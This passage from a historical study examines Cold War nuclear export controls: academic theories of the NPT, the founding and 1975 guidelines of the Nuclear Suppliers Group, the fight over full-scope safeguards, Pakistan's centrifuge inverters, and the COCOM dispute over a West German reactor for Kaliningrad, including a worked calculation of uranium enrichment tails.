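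The embargo may even have helped the treaty in one respect. Cameron argues that allies tolerated American deals with Moscow partly because Washington kept improving its forces, which made its promise to defend them more believable and gave them less reason to build a bomb. McNamara told the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, that both countries should continue to expand their forces under the test ban. Cameron is discussing weapons, not trade, but COCOM existed to protect the same military lead. If he is right, relaxing the embargo to please Moscow could have made West Germany harder to reassure.

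### The collusion theory

The treaty divided countries by whether they had the bomb, so each superpower had to restrain its own friends as well as its rival's. Scholars had usually explained the treaty either as a cartel, through which the superpowers imposed their terms on everyone else, or as a grand bargain, in which most countries willingly gave up the bomb in return for benefits. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) combined the two explanations in a game-theoretic model, which describes mathematically how each government's best choice depends on what the others do.

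Their argument starts with a superpower deciding whether to let an ally have nuclear weapons. The weapons would make the ally stronger against the rival superpower but also more independent, as the United States had found with France and the Soviet Union with China. A superpower might accept that loss of influence if only its own allies got the bomb, but its rival would probably respond by arming its own allies. The military gains would then largely cancel out, while both superpowers would have lost influence over their allies, so they would do better to arm nobody.

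Knowing this is not enough to restrain either superpower, because each could still gain by making an exception for a friend while the other made none. So neither will press its friends to stay non-nuclear unless it expects the other to do the same. Coe and Vaynman call the resulting cooperation collusion because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at other countries' expense.

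The theory predicts different behaviour from two kinds of third state. As Maddux and Macdonald (2017) summarise it in *Article Review Forum 68*, most states would rather live without the bomb than in a world full of nuclear powers, and they comply willingly if they trust the superpowers to restrain the rest. A few want the bomb whatever others do, and the superpowers must coerce them, or the other states would lose their reason to comply. This is feasible only because the group is small, since coercing most countries would take too many resources.

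Coe and Vaynman tested the theory with data on how the superpowers reacted when countries failed to join the treaty or comply with it, and found support for its predictions. In his contribution to the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues, Coe reports that after the mid-1960s the United States opposed proliferation in every case, even when a country never sought weapons but seemed interested in them or capable of building them. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced proliferation, contrary to earlier studies.

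Consistent opposition is weaker evidence than consistent enforcement would be. Washington opposed the Israeli, Pakistani and South African programmes but later settled for understandings that those governments would not test or openly declare a bomb. The political scientist Nicholas Miller points out in the same roundtable that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started weapons programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty was already in force. American sanctions became much stronger soon afterwards, so it is hard to tell how much of the later restraint was due to the treaty. Miller's statistical model suggests that joining the treaty and depending on the United States each made a country less likely to seek the bomb.

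### Dominoes, parity and Germany

Miller (2015) also disagrees about why American policy changed. He argues that Washington would consider letting some allies have the bomb until it came to fear "nuclear dominoes", with one country's bomb leading others to build their own. He traces that fear chiefly to China's test, and American intelligence estimates support him. In 1963 analysts thought India probably would not start a weapons programme in response to a Chinese test, but in 1964, after the test, they put the chances that it would at better than even.

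Coe replies that the change began earlier, after France's first test in 1960. From 1961 Kennedy discouraged allies from acquiring nuclear weapons, put electronic locks on American warheads in Europe and backed the Irish resolution. Miller attributes these steps mostly to Kennedy's own beliefs and to worries about West Germany and China, and notes that Kennedy later offered France missiles in return for joining the multilateral force. Miller is more convincing about timing, because the multilateral force was the main obstacle to the treaty, and Coe and Vaynman themselves say that Washington dropped it after deliberations prompted by China's test. But the collusion theory explains why Moscow agreed to help, while Washington's fear of a nuclear domino effect does not.

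The historian Leopoldo Nuti, who reviewed Coe and Vaynman's article for *Article Review Forum 68*, thinks their theory treats proliferation too much in isolation from the wider Cold War. He attributes the treaty mainly to strategic parity, which the Soviet Union gradually reached by building nuclear forces comparable to America's. While the United States could threaten the Soviet Union without much fear of retaliation, it made sense to strengthen NATO by placing missiles in allied countries and giving those countries some say over them. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, an ally able to launch nuclear weapons itself could draw the United States into a catastrophic war. Washington then had good reason to centralise control of nuclear weapons and stabilise Europe with Moscow's help.

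Nuti says that the Soviet Union's main concern was always Germany, not China. He cites research by Balazs Szalontai that quotes a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations as saying the treaty "is directed against the FRG", meaning West Germany. The diplomat added that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would not cause serious international tension, whereas a West German one could bring a third world war. Consistent with this ranking, the Soviet Union later avoided criticising India's 1974 test, partly because West Germany had by then signed the treaty and partly because a nuclear India could help balance China.

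Nuti's account explains Soviet motives better than the collusion theory, which emphasizes unruly allies. It explains less well why the treaty covered the whole world, since an agreement about Germany alone would have met the fear the diplomat described. Cameron's history suggests why both governments accepted a wider treaty. Washington was alarmed about India and others as well as Germany, and could hardly ask Bonn to accept a ban that singled it out. Moscow could settle the German question by agreeing to a general rule, and it had some interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb.

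### The nuclear market

Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, is more sceptical about how much the superpowers achieved in the 1960s. In her account, when many suppliers compete to sell nuclear technology, a country that wants a bomb can play them off against each other to get a lower price or looser rules. Great powers can prevent this by organising the suppliers into a cartel, but intense rivalry gives them reasons to undermine each other. She therefore expects strong control of the market only when one great power dominates, or when two have a fairly mild rivalry.

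She tests this with records of who supplied 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, the two processes that can produce material for a bomb. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology were largely unrestricted until 1974 and fell sharply after the superpowers began working together in the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975. Seven countries acquired the bomb between 1945 and 1974, but only two did between 1975 and 1990.

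The fall in sales of sensitive technology is better evidence for Gheorghe's theory than the fall in the number of new nuclear powers. The period before 1975 was almost twice as long as the one from 1975 to 1990, and its seven new nuclear powers include the United States and the Soviet Union, which were supposed to be controlling the market. Excluding those two, a new nuclear power appeared about once every six years in the first period and once every eight years in the second.

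The NPT is an awkward case for her argument. She classes the whole period from 1945 to 1974 as one of intense superpower rivalry, yet Washington and Moscow agreed on the treaty during the Vietnam War, while the embargo was in force. Her evidence suggests that they could agree on a general rule when tension was high but did not jointly restrain their exporters until relations improved.

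## Nuclear export coordination with the Soviet Union as a member

The NPT's export rule did not list the equipment that needed safeguards, and it bound only the governments that had joined the treaty. After India's test in May 1974, the United States set out to bring the main exporters, including France, into a separate arrangement. The Soviet Union agreed to take part before France did, and it usually favoured stricter rules than France would accept.

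### The gap that India exposed

Western exporters had already tried to coordinate in the 1960s, when India was looking for a power reactor and the United States organised a Western Suppliers Group to discuss safeguards. Drawing largely on British government files, Stewart (2025) reports in *Finally a functional regime* that the group's members reached a shared understanding of the problem but did not agree on common controls. France insisted on judging each sale separately. Canada had already sold India, without safeguards, the reactor that produced the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test, partly because the two governments had agreed on the sale before the IAEA existed.

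The Zangger Committee later took on the narrower task of working out which equipment and material counted as "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use under Article III of the NPT. Its trigger list therefore left out know-how, including the technology for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel. COCOM had a similar weakness, as the Bucy task force argued in 1976. The Soviet Union had accepted the trigger list, and in October 1974 it wrote to the IAEA about its nuclear export procedures.

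In March 1974, before India's test, American officials warned in an interagency report (published by the National Security Archive) that exporters might ignore the committee if they feared France would undercut them by selling the same goods without safeguards. Charles Van Doren, a senior American arms control official, told the British that it might have been wiser not to tie the committee's conclusions to the NPT, because the link made them unacceptable to France.

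### Moscow agrees first

Kissinger wanted other countries to share the work of preventing proliferation. At a staff meeting on 2 August 1974 he argued that any new nuclear power would threaten fifty other countries before it threatened the United States, and that Americans should not go "charging around the world, like Don Quixote". He decided to start with Moscow and Paris, and later chose a small, discreet meeting of the main nuclear exporters over a large public conference.

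According to the National Security Archive, Kissinger and his advisers took it for granted that the Soviet Union should be involved from the start. It was not yet a major nuclear exporter, but it could become one, and it had followed nonproliferation norms in its nuclear dealings. They were less sure how Soviet officials would feel about being the only communists in a group of American allies, so they planned to assure them that Soviet allies could join later.

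In September, President Ford and Kissinger discussed the idea with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, in the Oval Office. Kissinger complained that countries were competing to sell reactors, and said that France had sold four to Iran under safeguards Washington knew nothing about. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he suggested that the two governments agree on safeguards first and then approach the Europeans. He was proposing to work with COCOM's main target to restrain exports by France, a COCOM member.

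Walter Stoessel, the American ambassador in Moscow, held more detailed talks in October. The Ford Library's *Nuclear Export Controls and Non-Proliferation*, an American briefing paper on those talks, describes the Soviets as completely willing to go beyond the trigger list and discuss enrichment and reprocessing technology, as well as special limits on sales to regions such as the Middle East. They also wanted to talk about recruiting more parties to the NPT and about the organisation of the IAEA, which Stoessel put off to other meetings.

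The United States was mainly concerned that the Soviet Union might prefer a bilateral deal, which other exporters could ignore. By the end of the talks, Morokhov, one of the Soviet negotiators, said he personally favoured a conference. By late December, the Soviet Union, Britain and Canada had agreed to attend. West Germany would come only if the other key suppliers did, Japan had not replied, and France was undecided.

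### What France asked for

In the autumn of 1974 American officials did not know whether France would apply any safeguards to its nuclear exports, Elliott and Lodal recalled a year later. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing was more worried about proliferation than they realised. In December he told Ford that France would stay outside the NPT but follow its rules.

French diplomats worried that if France joined a suppliers' group, countries without a nuclear industry would see it as part of a cartel holding them back. Stewart found that French officials also wanted to avoid creating a version of COCOM for nuclear technology. At the Martinique summit, the two presidents' discussion stressed uniform rules without a central licensing body, according to *Memorandum of Conversation* (2023), an archive's summary of the meeting.

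Kissinger needed France because West Germany and Japan were unlikely to take part without it. In April 1975 he accepted the French conditions that the group would decide by consensus and meet confidentially, and that its decisions would not affect contracts already signed. France also sought American concessions in COCOM in return for attending.

Under these terms, the nuclear suppliers could not veto one another's sales, as COCOM members could. Each supplier decided for itself whether a sale complied with the common rules, and needed the others' consent only to change those rules. So Moscow could not block a West German or French reactor sale, nor could Western governments block Soviet sales.

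### The guidelines of 1975

At their first London meeting, in April 1975, the seven governments agreed on most of what they would demand from buyers. Elliott and Lodal report that they disagreed considerably only about enrichment and reprocessing exports. France would not make such exports conditional on safeguards over the buyer's whole nuclear industry, West Germany generally supported France, and the other exporters would not accept stricter conditions than France did. The group met again in June and September and finished its guidelines in November.

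| Subject | American proposal, autumn 1974 | Guidelines, November 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful use | Supply only under agreements on peaceful use | The buyer's government promises not to use the goods for any nuclear explosive |
| Safeguards | IAEA safeguards on all nuclear supplies | IAEA safeguards on trigger-list items |
| Physical protection | Appropriate requirements for materials and facilities | The buyer must secure materials and facilities |
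| Enrichment and reprocessing | Special restraint, including comprehensive safeguards and multinational plants | Restraint; multinational plants and supplier involvement encouraged but not required; no enrichment above 20 per cent without the supplier's consent |
| Unstable regions | Stringent conditions on sensitive supplies | Suppliers consult one another about sensitive cases |
| Retransfer | Not among the five main points | The original conditions still apply if the buyer passes the goods on |

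The promise about explosives ruled out India's argument that its test had been peaceful. The retransfer rule was meant to stop a buyer from passing on a reactor or its products to a country that had made no promises. The suppliers also drew up a new trigger list, based on the Zangger Committee's, that included enrichment and reprocessing technology. A company selling the know-how for running a centrifuge plant now needed safeguards on the sale even if it sold none of the machines.

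The guidelines applied only to exports to non-nuclear-weapon states, so they did not affect the superpowers' own arsenals. One of Britain's aims in the talks was to protect its status as a nuclear-weapon state. Japan and Canada argued for rules that would apply to all states, according to *Pages 44-47 from FCO 66758* (2023), a summary of a British draft from the November meeting. Each government adopted the guidelines as its own policy, not as a treaty.

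The United States had wanted to require exporters to help run any enrichment or reprocessing plant they sold, but after strong opposition this was only encouraged. Elliott and Lodal had warned in September that the likely agreement would still allow West Germany's planned nuclear sale to Brazil and French sales of reprocessing technology to South Korea and Pakistan. They thought that the United States could probably isolate France and West Germany by insisting on stricter terms, but that it had little leverage over either country and might wreck the talks.

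George Vest, who led the American effort at the State Department, thought the guidelines closed many loopholes in earlier nuclear agreements, but recognised that they could not stop a country from developing a weapon with its own technology.

### Who wanted full-scope safeguards

Under the guidelines, a country could import a reactor, open it to inspectors, and build another plant elsewhere that nobody inspected. Full-scope safeguards would have closed this gap. France objected that this was tantamount to imposing the NPT's obligations on countries that had refused to sign it. The positions of six of the founders were as follows:

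| Government | 1975–76 | 1977–78 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Strongly in favour, but gave way to reach agreement | Proposed adding sanctions to the guidelines |
| Britain | In favour, and sought a compromise with France | Drafted an amendment with the Soviet Union |
| Soviet Union | Co-sponsored an IAEA resolution on the subject | Drafted an amendment with Britain |
| United States | Proposed them for sensitive exports, then avoided confronting France | Lobbied for them and adopted them as its own export rule |
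| France | Opposed | Opposed |
| West Germany | Generally sided with France | Opposed |

In the summer of 1975, British officials believed that four of the seven suppliers supported full-scope safeguards and that two more would go along if France did. They looked for a formula that France could accept. One idea was "contamination", under which any plant that handled safeguarded material would come under safeguards. In a letter that Stewart quotes from the British files, the writer hoped that France would find this almost as unattractive as full-scope safeguards and might then agree to require full-scope safeguards at least from buyers of sensitive technology. France instead suggested safeguards on any material produced in the exported plant. Britain eventually proposed a compromise, but it satisfied nobody.

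Canada got little help from Washington, which had promised not to isolate France. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau raised the matter with Kissinger over lunch in October 1975. Trudeau came away believing he had Kissinger's full support, according to *Pages 53-59 from FCO 66758* (2023), a British record of talks in Washington that month. The National Security Archive describes the conversation as confused and suggests Kissinger may not have understood what Trudeau was asking for.

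Soviet support for full-scope safeguards became more visible after the guidelines were finished. In February 1976 the IAEA's board adopted a British resolution on such safeguards, and Hansard's *HC Deb 06 April 1976 vol 909 cc111-2W* (1976) lists the Soviet Union and the United States among the resolution's co-sponsors. At the suppliers' meeting of April 1977, Britain and the Soviet Union jointly proposed an amendment adding the safeguards to the guidelines. Most delegations supported it but France did not, according to *Pages 11-12 from FCO 66912* (2023), a summary of the British record.

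Bidgood finds that in London the Soviet Union regularly sided with the strict exporters, and so worked with the United States more often than American allies such as France, West Germany and Japan did. Sarkar (2018) likewise finds that, among the founding members, France and West Germany most often opposed American efforts to tighten controls, and notes that nuclear exports were lucrative for both.

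The Soviet Union had less to lose from stricter rules because it was not yet a major exporter, and the rules would mainly take business from French and West German companies. Stricter rules also suited its long-standing concern about West Germany's nuclear industry. In 1976 the Soviet news agency TASS covered the suppliers' meetings and drew attention to West Germany's deal with Brazil and a French deal with South Africa, according to *Page 11 from FCO 66844 Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy 1976* (2023). Soviet delegates still disagreed with the United States on some points. That year they told British officials that some American proposals seemed impractical, and Morokhov complained about recent American actions on safeguards.

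### Why the meetings stopped

The group grew to 15 members by 1977. Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland joined, as did East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia, which Washington had planned to include when it first approached Moscow. Cold War rivalry affected one membership decision: the United States hesitated to invite Brazil, partly because it did not want to expose their private talks to the Soviet Union.

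At a full meeting in September 1977, the group's members agreed to let the IAEA publish their guidelines. The State Department had been reluctant because the guidelines lacked full-scope safeguards, but it hoped that publication would ease suspicions of a secret cartel. A working group met in mid-1978 to discuss goods that had become subject to several suppliers' conditions at once, but the full group did not meet again until 1991.

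President Carter, who took office in January 1977, cared most about stopping the spread of reprocessing plants. He proposed an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle, which his officials hoped would persuade other governments that reprocessing was unnecessary. In mid-1977 Joseph Nye, the official in charge of nonproliferation, told the British that there was opposition to another suppliers' meeting before the study was finished. He later told Stewart that the study had kicked the dispute over full-scope safeguards "into the long grass". The study ended in the early 1980s without showing that reprocessing lacked value.

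Stewart blames the break chiefly on France's refusal to accept full-scope safeguards. French officials argued that another meeting would revive developing countries' fears that the exporters were ganging up on them. But Stewart cites a British record from May 1978 in which French officials said they would not block another meeting if the others generally wanted one. Stewart also thinks Washington felt it had pushed France as far as it could, and hoped its study would build agreement on reprocessing before the group discussed the subject again. American priorities therefore seem to have mattered too. France blocked a particular rule, but the group could have gone on discussing other problems.

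The Soviet Union, Britain and West Germany all wanted the meetings to continue. In talks with the British in April 1978, Soviet officials supported continuing them and stressed the importance of agreeing on full-scope safeguards, according to *Pages 21-25 from FCO 66/1098*. Stewart concludes that Cold War politics did not significantly hinder the group's progress. His evidence supports this for the talks on the guidelines, though rivalry with Moscow hampered the response to one country's purchases.

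### Pakistan's inverters

Pakistan had a contract for a French reprocessing plant, and the United States worked hard to get France to cancel it. By the time France did, Pakistan was pursuing uranium enrichment instead. In 1974, A. Q. Khan had supplied Pakistan with centrifuge designs from URENCO, a European enrichment consortium. He returned home the following year to run the enrichment programme, then used his contacts among URENCO's suppliers to buy parts.

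A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it at very high speed, and a device called an inverter supplies its motor with high-frequency power. Inverters also have ordinary industrial uses, such as in lifts. They were not on the trigger list, which covered only items made specifically for nuclear use. The suppliers had raised such "grey area" goods between 1975 and 1977 but never seriously discussed controlling them.

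Britain learned in 1976 that Pakistan wanted to buy inverters. It was slow to act, and the information does not seem to have spread widely. In a March 1978 State Department memorandum, published online by the National Security Archive, an American official recounts telling a British diplomat that Washington had no information about Pakistani work on centrifuges.

That October Britain decided to control inverter exports. The Department of Trade accepted this, though it doubted the controls would work and feared they would harm other trade. British officials also knew that Pakistan could take its order elsewhere, in which case the British manufacturer would lose a sale and Pakistan's programme would not slow. They therefore planned to approach the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland, which made suitable inverters, and then six countries that might be able to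 make them, including Canada and Japan.

Britain left out the Soviet Union, along with Eastern Europe, China, India and several others that it thought could make inverters if they wished. The Foreign Office gave its reasons in a note that Stewart quotes. Britain's main aim in Pakistan was to keep it from moving closer to the Soviet Union, and refusing the inverters would already strain relations. The Foreign Office called the Soviet stance on nonproliferation "generally tough", but it advised caution in approaching the Russians because they might be tempted to use the matter for political advantage. Moscow could, for instance, have told Pakistan that Britain was organising a boycott against it.

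The British also took into account France's preference for informal approaches over formal ones through the group. The United States had similar worries about secrecy. It did not yet want to approach countries close to having nuclear weapons, because some might refuse to help or might warn Pakistan. The Wilson Center's *Pakistan Proliferation Problem* (1978), a State Department cable, discusses how to approach the Soviet Union and China later.

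Stewart argues that regular meetings would have given suppliers a natural place to coordinate controls on such goods. They might have helped with a general list of dual-use items, but whether they would have helped with an urgent case like Pakistan's is less clear. Britain would have had to share what it knew with 14 other governments, four of them in the Soviet bloc, and its officials were reluctant to tell Moscow even privately. Leaving the Soviet Union out probably did little harm in this case, because the likeliest suppliers were Western. But Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978, so the new controls came late.

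Governments filled the gap piecemeal in the 1980s. In 1981 Britain proposed controls on centrifuge components in the Zangger Committee, which had more members and drew its authority from the NPT. But the committee could only interpret a treaty rule about specially designed items, so its measures were limited. Britain, the United States and West Germany settled other cases bilaterally, and countries' controls still differed widely.

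### Agreement on dual-use goods

The suppliers reconvened in The Hague in March 1991, after the Gulf War had drawn attention to Iraq's secret nuclear programme. Carlton Thorne, who chaired their working group on dual-use goods, said that governments had long understood the problem but that the war gave them the support they needed to act quickly. A Soviet representative at first told the British that the group should not return in its old form and should include major buyers such as India. When Britain checked with Moscow, it found that the Soviet government regretted the absence of new suppliers but welcomed the meeting.

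France had also changed its position. By March 1991 it was ready to move forward on full-scope safeguards, and it joined the NPT in August 1992. At a meeting in Warsaw that ended on 3 April 1992, the suppliers made these safeguards a condition of significant new nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states, with exceptions for safety and existing contracts. In 1994 other members were concerned that Russia was breaking the rule by supplying India with a power reactor and enriched uranium.

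The working group took four sessions to draft the dual-use rules, which members adopted at the same Warsaw meeting. The rules consisted of guidelines, a list of controlled items and a memorandum of understanding on how to apply them. A government that refused an export would notify the others, making it harder for the buyer to place the same order elsewhere, as Britain had feared Pakistan would do. The memorandum also let members keep out governments they considered undesirable, according to *Pages 43-44 from FCO 177-695* (2023), a summary of British papers on the draft.

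Members negotiated these rules while COCOM was removing certain nuclear-related items from its own list. The new rules were meant to keep such goods from would-be nuclear powers, and Russia, the embargo's former target, now applied them too. Stewart does not suggest that the embargo had prevented an earlier agreement. But when COCOM was at its strictest, Moscow and the West shared rules only for specifically nuclear goods and technology, not for the dual-use products that caused most of the arguments within COCOM.

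## Disputes where the embargo and nonproliferation policy met

COCOM's atomic energy list and the nuclear suppliers' trigger list both covered reactors. In 1974 and 1975 the United States argued repeatedly with its allies about nuclear trade with the Soviet Union. Each time, it had to decide whether to use COCOM to advance its nonproliferation policy as well as its military rivalry with Moscow.

### A reactor for Kaliningrad

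Before the 1973 oil crisis, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev offered West Germany and West Berlin electricity from a new nuclear power station in Kaliningrad. *Energy Diplomacy* (Bösch 2014) traces the plan using West German government files. The West German company Kraftwerk Union would build the station, and the Soviet Union would pay for it in electricity. A 1975 American interagency study, *Options Paper Prepared by the Verification Panel Working Group* (Foreign Relations of the United States), puts the reactor's capacity at 1,300 megawatts and its price at $540 million. West Germany would also send 550,000 kilograms of natural uranium, worth $75 million, for Soviet plants to enrich, and would then make the enriched uranium into the reactor's first load of fuel.

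The power line would cross Poland and East Germany on its way to West Berlin and West Germany. West Berlin, an enclave inside East Germany, generated its own electricity and was running short of room for power stations. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt also wanted Moscow to agree to a line joining the city to West Germany because this would acknowledge the tie between them more concretely than Moscow ever had. Because the line would serve both places, nobody could cut off West Berlin without cutting off West Germany too. Bonn told Washington that if the supply were cut off, the city's reserve plants could cover 80 per cent of its needs.

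Kraftwerk Union needed a COCOM exception, which any member could veto. The United States said it would agree only if the Soviet Union accepted IAEA safeguards on the reactor. Britain also refused at first, but by the time President Ford had to decide, every other member was ready to approve the sale. At Washington's request, Schmidt raised safeguards with Soviet leaders in Moscow in October 1974. They refused, arguing that the NPT did not require safeguards in nuclear-weapon states.

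They were right about the treaty, and the United States had supported its exemption for the nuclear powers. The United States was therefore using its embargo against the Soviet Union to demand something that the treaty, which both had joined, did not require.

### Why Washington wanted inspections

The United States required safeguards on all its own nuclear exports, including those to Britain, France and China. Inspections could be useful in a nuclear-weapon state that was short of material for bombs, since it might divert some from civilian use. But the Soviet Union had plenty, and American officials thought it very unlikely to divert anything from the Kaliningrad plant.

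Their main reason for demanding safeguards there was to protect the NPT's reputation. Many non-nuclear-weapon states resented having to admit inspectors when the superpowers did not have to, which was partly why the United States and Britain had offered to open their own civilian facilities to inspection. National Security Decision Memorandum 261, a presidential directive written for a possible American reactor sale to China, had also reaffirmed that safeguards should apply to nuclear exports to communist countries from any COCOM member, so Washington was applying an American rule to its allies' exports.

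The working group doubted that this made sense in the Soviet case because it thought the real military risk lay in know-how. Soviet reactor builders lagged behind the West in welding, instrumentation and quality control. Long contact with West German engineers might teach them "black art" skills that would help them build better submarine reactors. IAEA inspectors, who account for nuclear material, could not stop those skills from being passed on. According to the group's paper in Foreign Relations of the United States, Washington was relying on Moscow's refusal to accept inspectors as a way to block the sale, and so avoiding the question of whether the technology was too sensitive to sell.

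The group set out four options:

| Option | Main arguments for | Main arguments against |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep insisting on IAEA safeguards | Prevents any leak of technology; treats all buyers alike, which supports nonproliferation policy | Angers West Germany; is hard to defend and so could weaken COCOM; West Germany might sell anyway |
| 2. Veto the sale because of the technology, and leave the safeguards question open | Prevents any leak; avoids a quarrel over safeguards during the NPT review conference and suppliers' talks | May anger West Germany; weakens COCOM if the technical case is poor; may not stop the sale |
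| 3. Approve the sale if the spent fuel, or an equal amount of plutonium, goes to the West | Serves the purpose of safeguards without inspectors; helps West Berlin | Does not protect know-how; may look discriminatory to non-nuclear-weapon states; is uneconomic |
| 4. Approve the sale, and require safeguards in COCOM only where there is a substantial risk of diversion | Ties COCOM's rule to a military purpose; preserves good relations with West Germany | May let some technology leak; would probably draw criticism from Congress |

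A variant of Option 3 would have worked only at Kaliningrad, where the reactor would send all its electricity abroad. A reactor's plutonium output depends partly on how much energy it produces, so Western governments could have measured the power arriving in West Berlin and West Germany to look for signs of large-scale diversion. The working group worried that China and other buyers would then ask for substitutes of their own.

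Option 4 left open what to do about American companies. If the United States kept demanding safeguards on its own exports, European firms would win the Soviet orders, but if it stopped, non-nuclear-weapon states would have better grounds to accuse it of discrimination.

### Kissinger's case for letting the sale go ahead

The agencies gave their views in mid-May 1975. The Energy Research and Development Administration, which ran the government's nuclear programmes, had no objection to the sale as long as safeguards applied. The Defense Department thought the technology probably posed a minimal threat, but it also wanted safeguards and a study of nuclear trade with the Soviet Union. Nobody expected Moscow to admit inspectors, so both positions amounted to blocking the sale.

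The CIA considered a quarrel with West Germany worse than any likely damage from the sale, including damage to American nonproliferation policy. The State Department favoured Option 4 and wanted to encourage Bonn to negotiate some substitute for inspections, without making this a condition. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency made no specific recommendation, asking only that the decision fit American aims in the nuclear suppliers' talks and take account of the timing of those talks.

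In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger advised Ford that the American position was untenable. The reactor's technology was unclassified and dated from before 1968, so selling it posed no real danger, and safeguards would not have protected the technology anyway. More broadly, he argued that COCOM members had agreed to an embargo to protect Western strategic interests, and that Washington could not reasonably use their consent to make them adopt other American policies.

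Kissinger's argument was persuasive about the Soviet Union, but COCOM's purpose was less clear-cut than he suggested. Almost ten years earlier, members had agreed on procedures for allowing reactor sales to the Soviet bloc under IAEA safeguards, so COCOM had been applying a nonproliferation rule for years. Kissinger wanted to keep that rule for communist countries without nuclear weapons, because the West had a strategic interest in stopping them from building any.

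China was harder to classify. It had nuclear weapons but much less material for making them than the Soviet Union, so in theory it had more reason to divert imported fuel. An earlier American study had judged diversion highly unlikely with the kind of reactor and fuel China might buy. The State Department accepted that its approach could one day mean treating China more strictly than the Soviet Union, and proposed to handle such cases individually.

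Ford accepted Kissinger's recommendation. Kissinger informed the agencies in *National Security Decision Memorandum 298* that the United States would agree to the exception on two conditions. The Soviet Union had to supply the uranium for the fuel and promise to use the reactor and its plutonium only for peaceful purposes. In future COCOM cases, the United States would require safeguards for nuclear-weapon states only where an export created a significant risk of diversion. Ford also ordered a study of American nuclear trade with communist countries to reconcile American export rules with the position in COCOM.

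The uranium condition removed West Germany's 550,000 kilograms from the deal, so the Soviet Union would have had no Western uranium to divert. The peaceful-use promise resembled the letters COCOM already collected from Soviet computer buyers, and without inspectors at the plant it was just as hard to verify.

### What became of the plant

The project was never built. By the summer of 1975, the main obstacle was the route of the power line. Reuters' *Brandt in Moscow* reported in July that West Germany insisted on running the line through West Berlin. East Germany wanted it to go through Magdeburg instead, to avoid tying West Berlin more closely to West Germany. Willy Brandt, Schmidt's predecessor, believed after talks with Brezhnev that the two governments might still sign an agreement that year.

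*Gestörte Leitung nach Königsberg* (Nawrocki, 1975) reported at the end of October that East Germany wanted to carry out the West Berlin energy project itself. *Keinen Sinn mehr* (Der Spiegel, 1976), published on 5 April, reported that Bonn and Moscow had let the Kaliningrad plan fail the week before. Bösch attributes the failure partly to East German protests and to the difficulty of bringing electricity safely across East German territory. Moscow officially said the project was not profitable enough.

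Bösch also mentions American opposition, which he attributes to a fear of blackmail over West Berlin's dependence on a power line through communist territory. This fear had nothing to do with proliferation or the leak of military technology, and he does not report that the United States renewed its COCOM veto.

The veto held up approval from at least October 1974 until Ford's decision in mid-1975. But talks about the power line were also in trouble, so lifting the veto sooner might have made no difference. The American working group had warned that if those talks broke down while Washington was still refusing its consent, West Germans might wrongly blame the United States for the whole failure. Some West German newspapers were already accusing Washington of protecting its own reactor industry.

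West European companies later sold reactor components to the Soviet Union, and in 1980 Moscow again offered to export electricity if the West provided the power stations.

### The uranium left behind

The United States also disagreed with its allies over uranium that Western companies sent to the Soviet Union for enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 0.711 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in a reactor, but many power reactors need fuel with about 3 per cent. An enrichment plant divides natural uranium into a smaller amount of enriched uranium and a larger amount of depleted uranium, known as tails. The tails still contain some uranium-235, which the plant could extract later.

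West German utilities began buying Soviet enrichment after Washington tightened its own supply terms for Western Europe in 1972. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 250*, Kissinger told the agencies concerned that President Nixon had decided to stay neutral on such purchases. Nixon wanted to consult allies about some limit on their dependence, and he ordered a study of what to do with the tails. The Soviet Union would keep or return them, as the customer preferred, but American policy in COCOM required their return.

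How much was at stake depended on how thoroughly the plant extracted the uranium-235. All the uranium that goes into the plant must come out as fuel or tails, and the same is true of the uranium-235. For 1 kilogram of 3 per cent fuel, with F kilograms of natural uranium going in and tails containing t per cent uranium-235, this gives

0.711 × F = 3 × 1 + t × (F − 1)

and therefore

F = (3 − t) / (0.711 − t).

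The results for the two levels are:

| For 1 kg of 3 per cent fuel | Tails at 0.2 per cent | Tails at 0.3 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium needed | 5.48 kg | 6.57 kg |
| Tails left over | 4.48 kg | 5.57 kg |
| Uranium-235 in the tails | 9.0 g | 16.7 g |
| Separative work, the standard measure of enrichment effort | 4.31 units | 3.42 units |

If the Soviet Union kept the 0.3 per cent tails and stripped them to 0.2 per cent, it could recover the equivalent of 1.09 kilograms of natural uranium for every kilogram of fuel it delivered, using 0.88 units of separative work. Stripping the tails further, from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent, would recover another 0.73 kilograms but take 1.67 units, almost three times as much work per kilogram recovered. A cut-off at 0.2 per cent would therefore have let the allies leave behind the tails least worth reprocessing.

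Under the original Kaliningrad deal, West Germany's 550,000 kilograms of natural uranium would have made about 84,000 kilograms of 3 per cent fuel at 0.3 per cent tails. Stripping the tails to 0.2 per cent would then have recovered the equivalent of about 91,000 kilograms of natural uranium. This was worth roughly $12 million at the price implied by the American figures for the deal, before the cost of the extra enrichment.

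West Germany, Britain and France regarded the tails as waste and resented paying to ship and store them. US officials concluded that the strategic value of the tails depended on how much natural uranium the Soviet Union had, which they did not know. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission wanted every shipment returned. The Defense Department also feared that conceding would weaken support for the embargo on other nuclear materials. Three other agencies, including the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, would have let the Soviet Union keep tails at or below 0.2 per cent. The State Department wanted to hold the existing position but compromise if the allies objected strongly.

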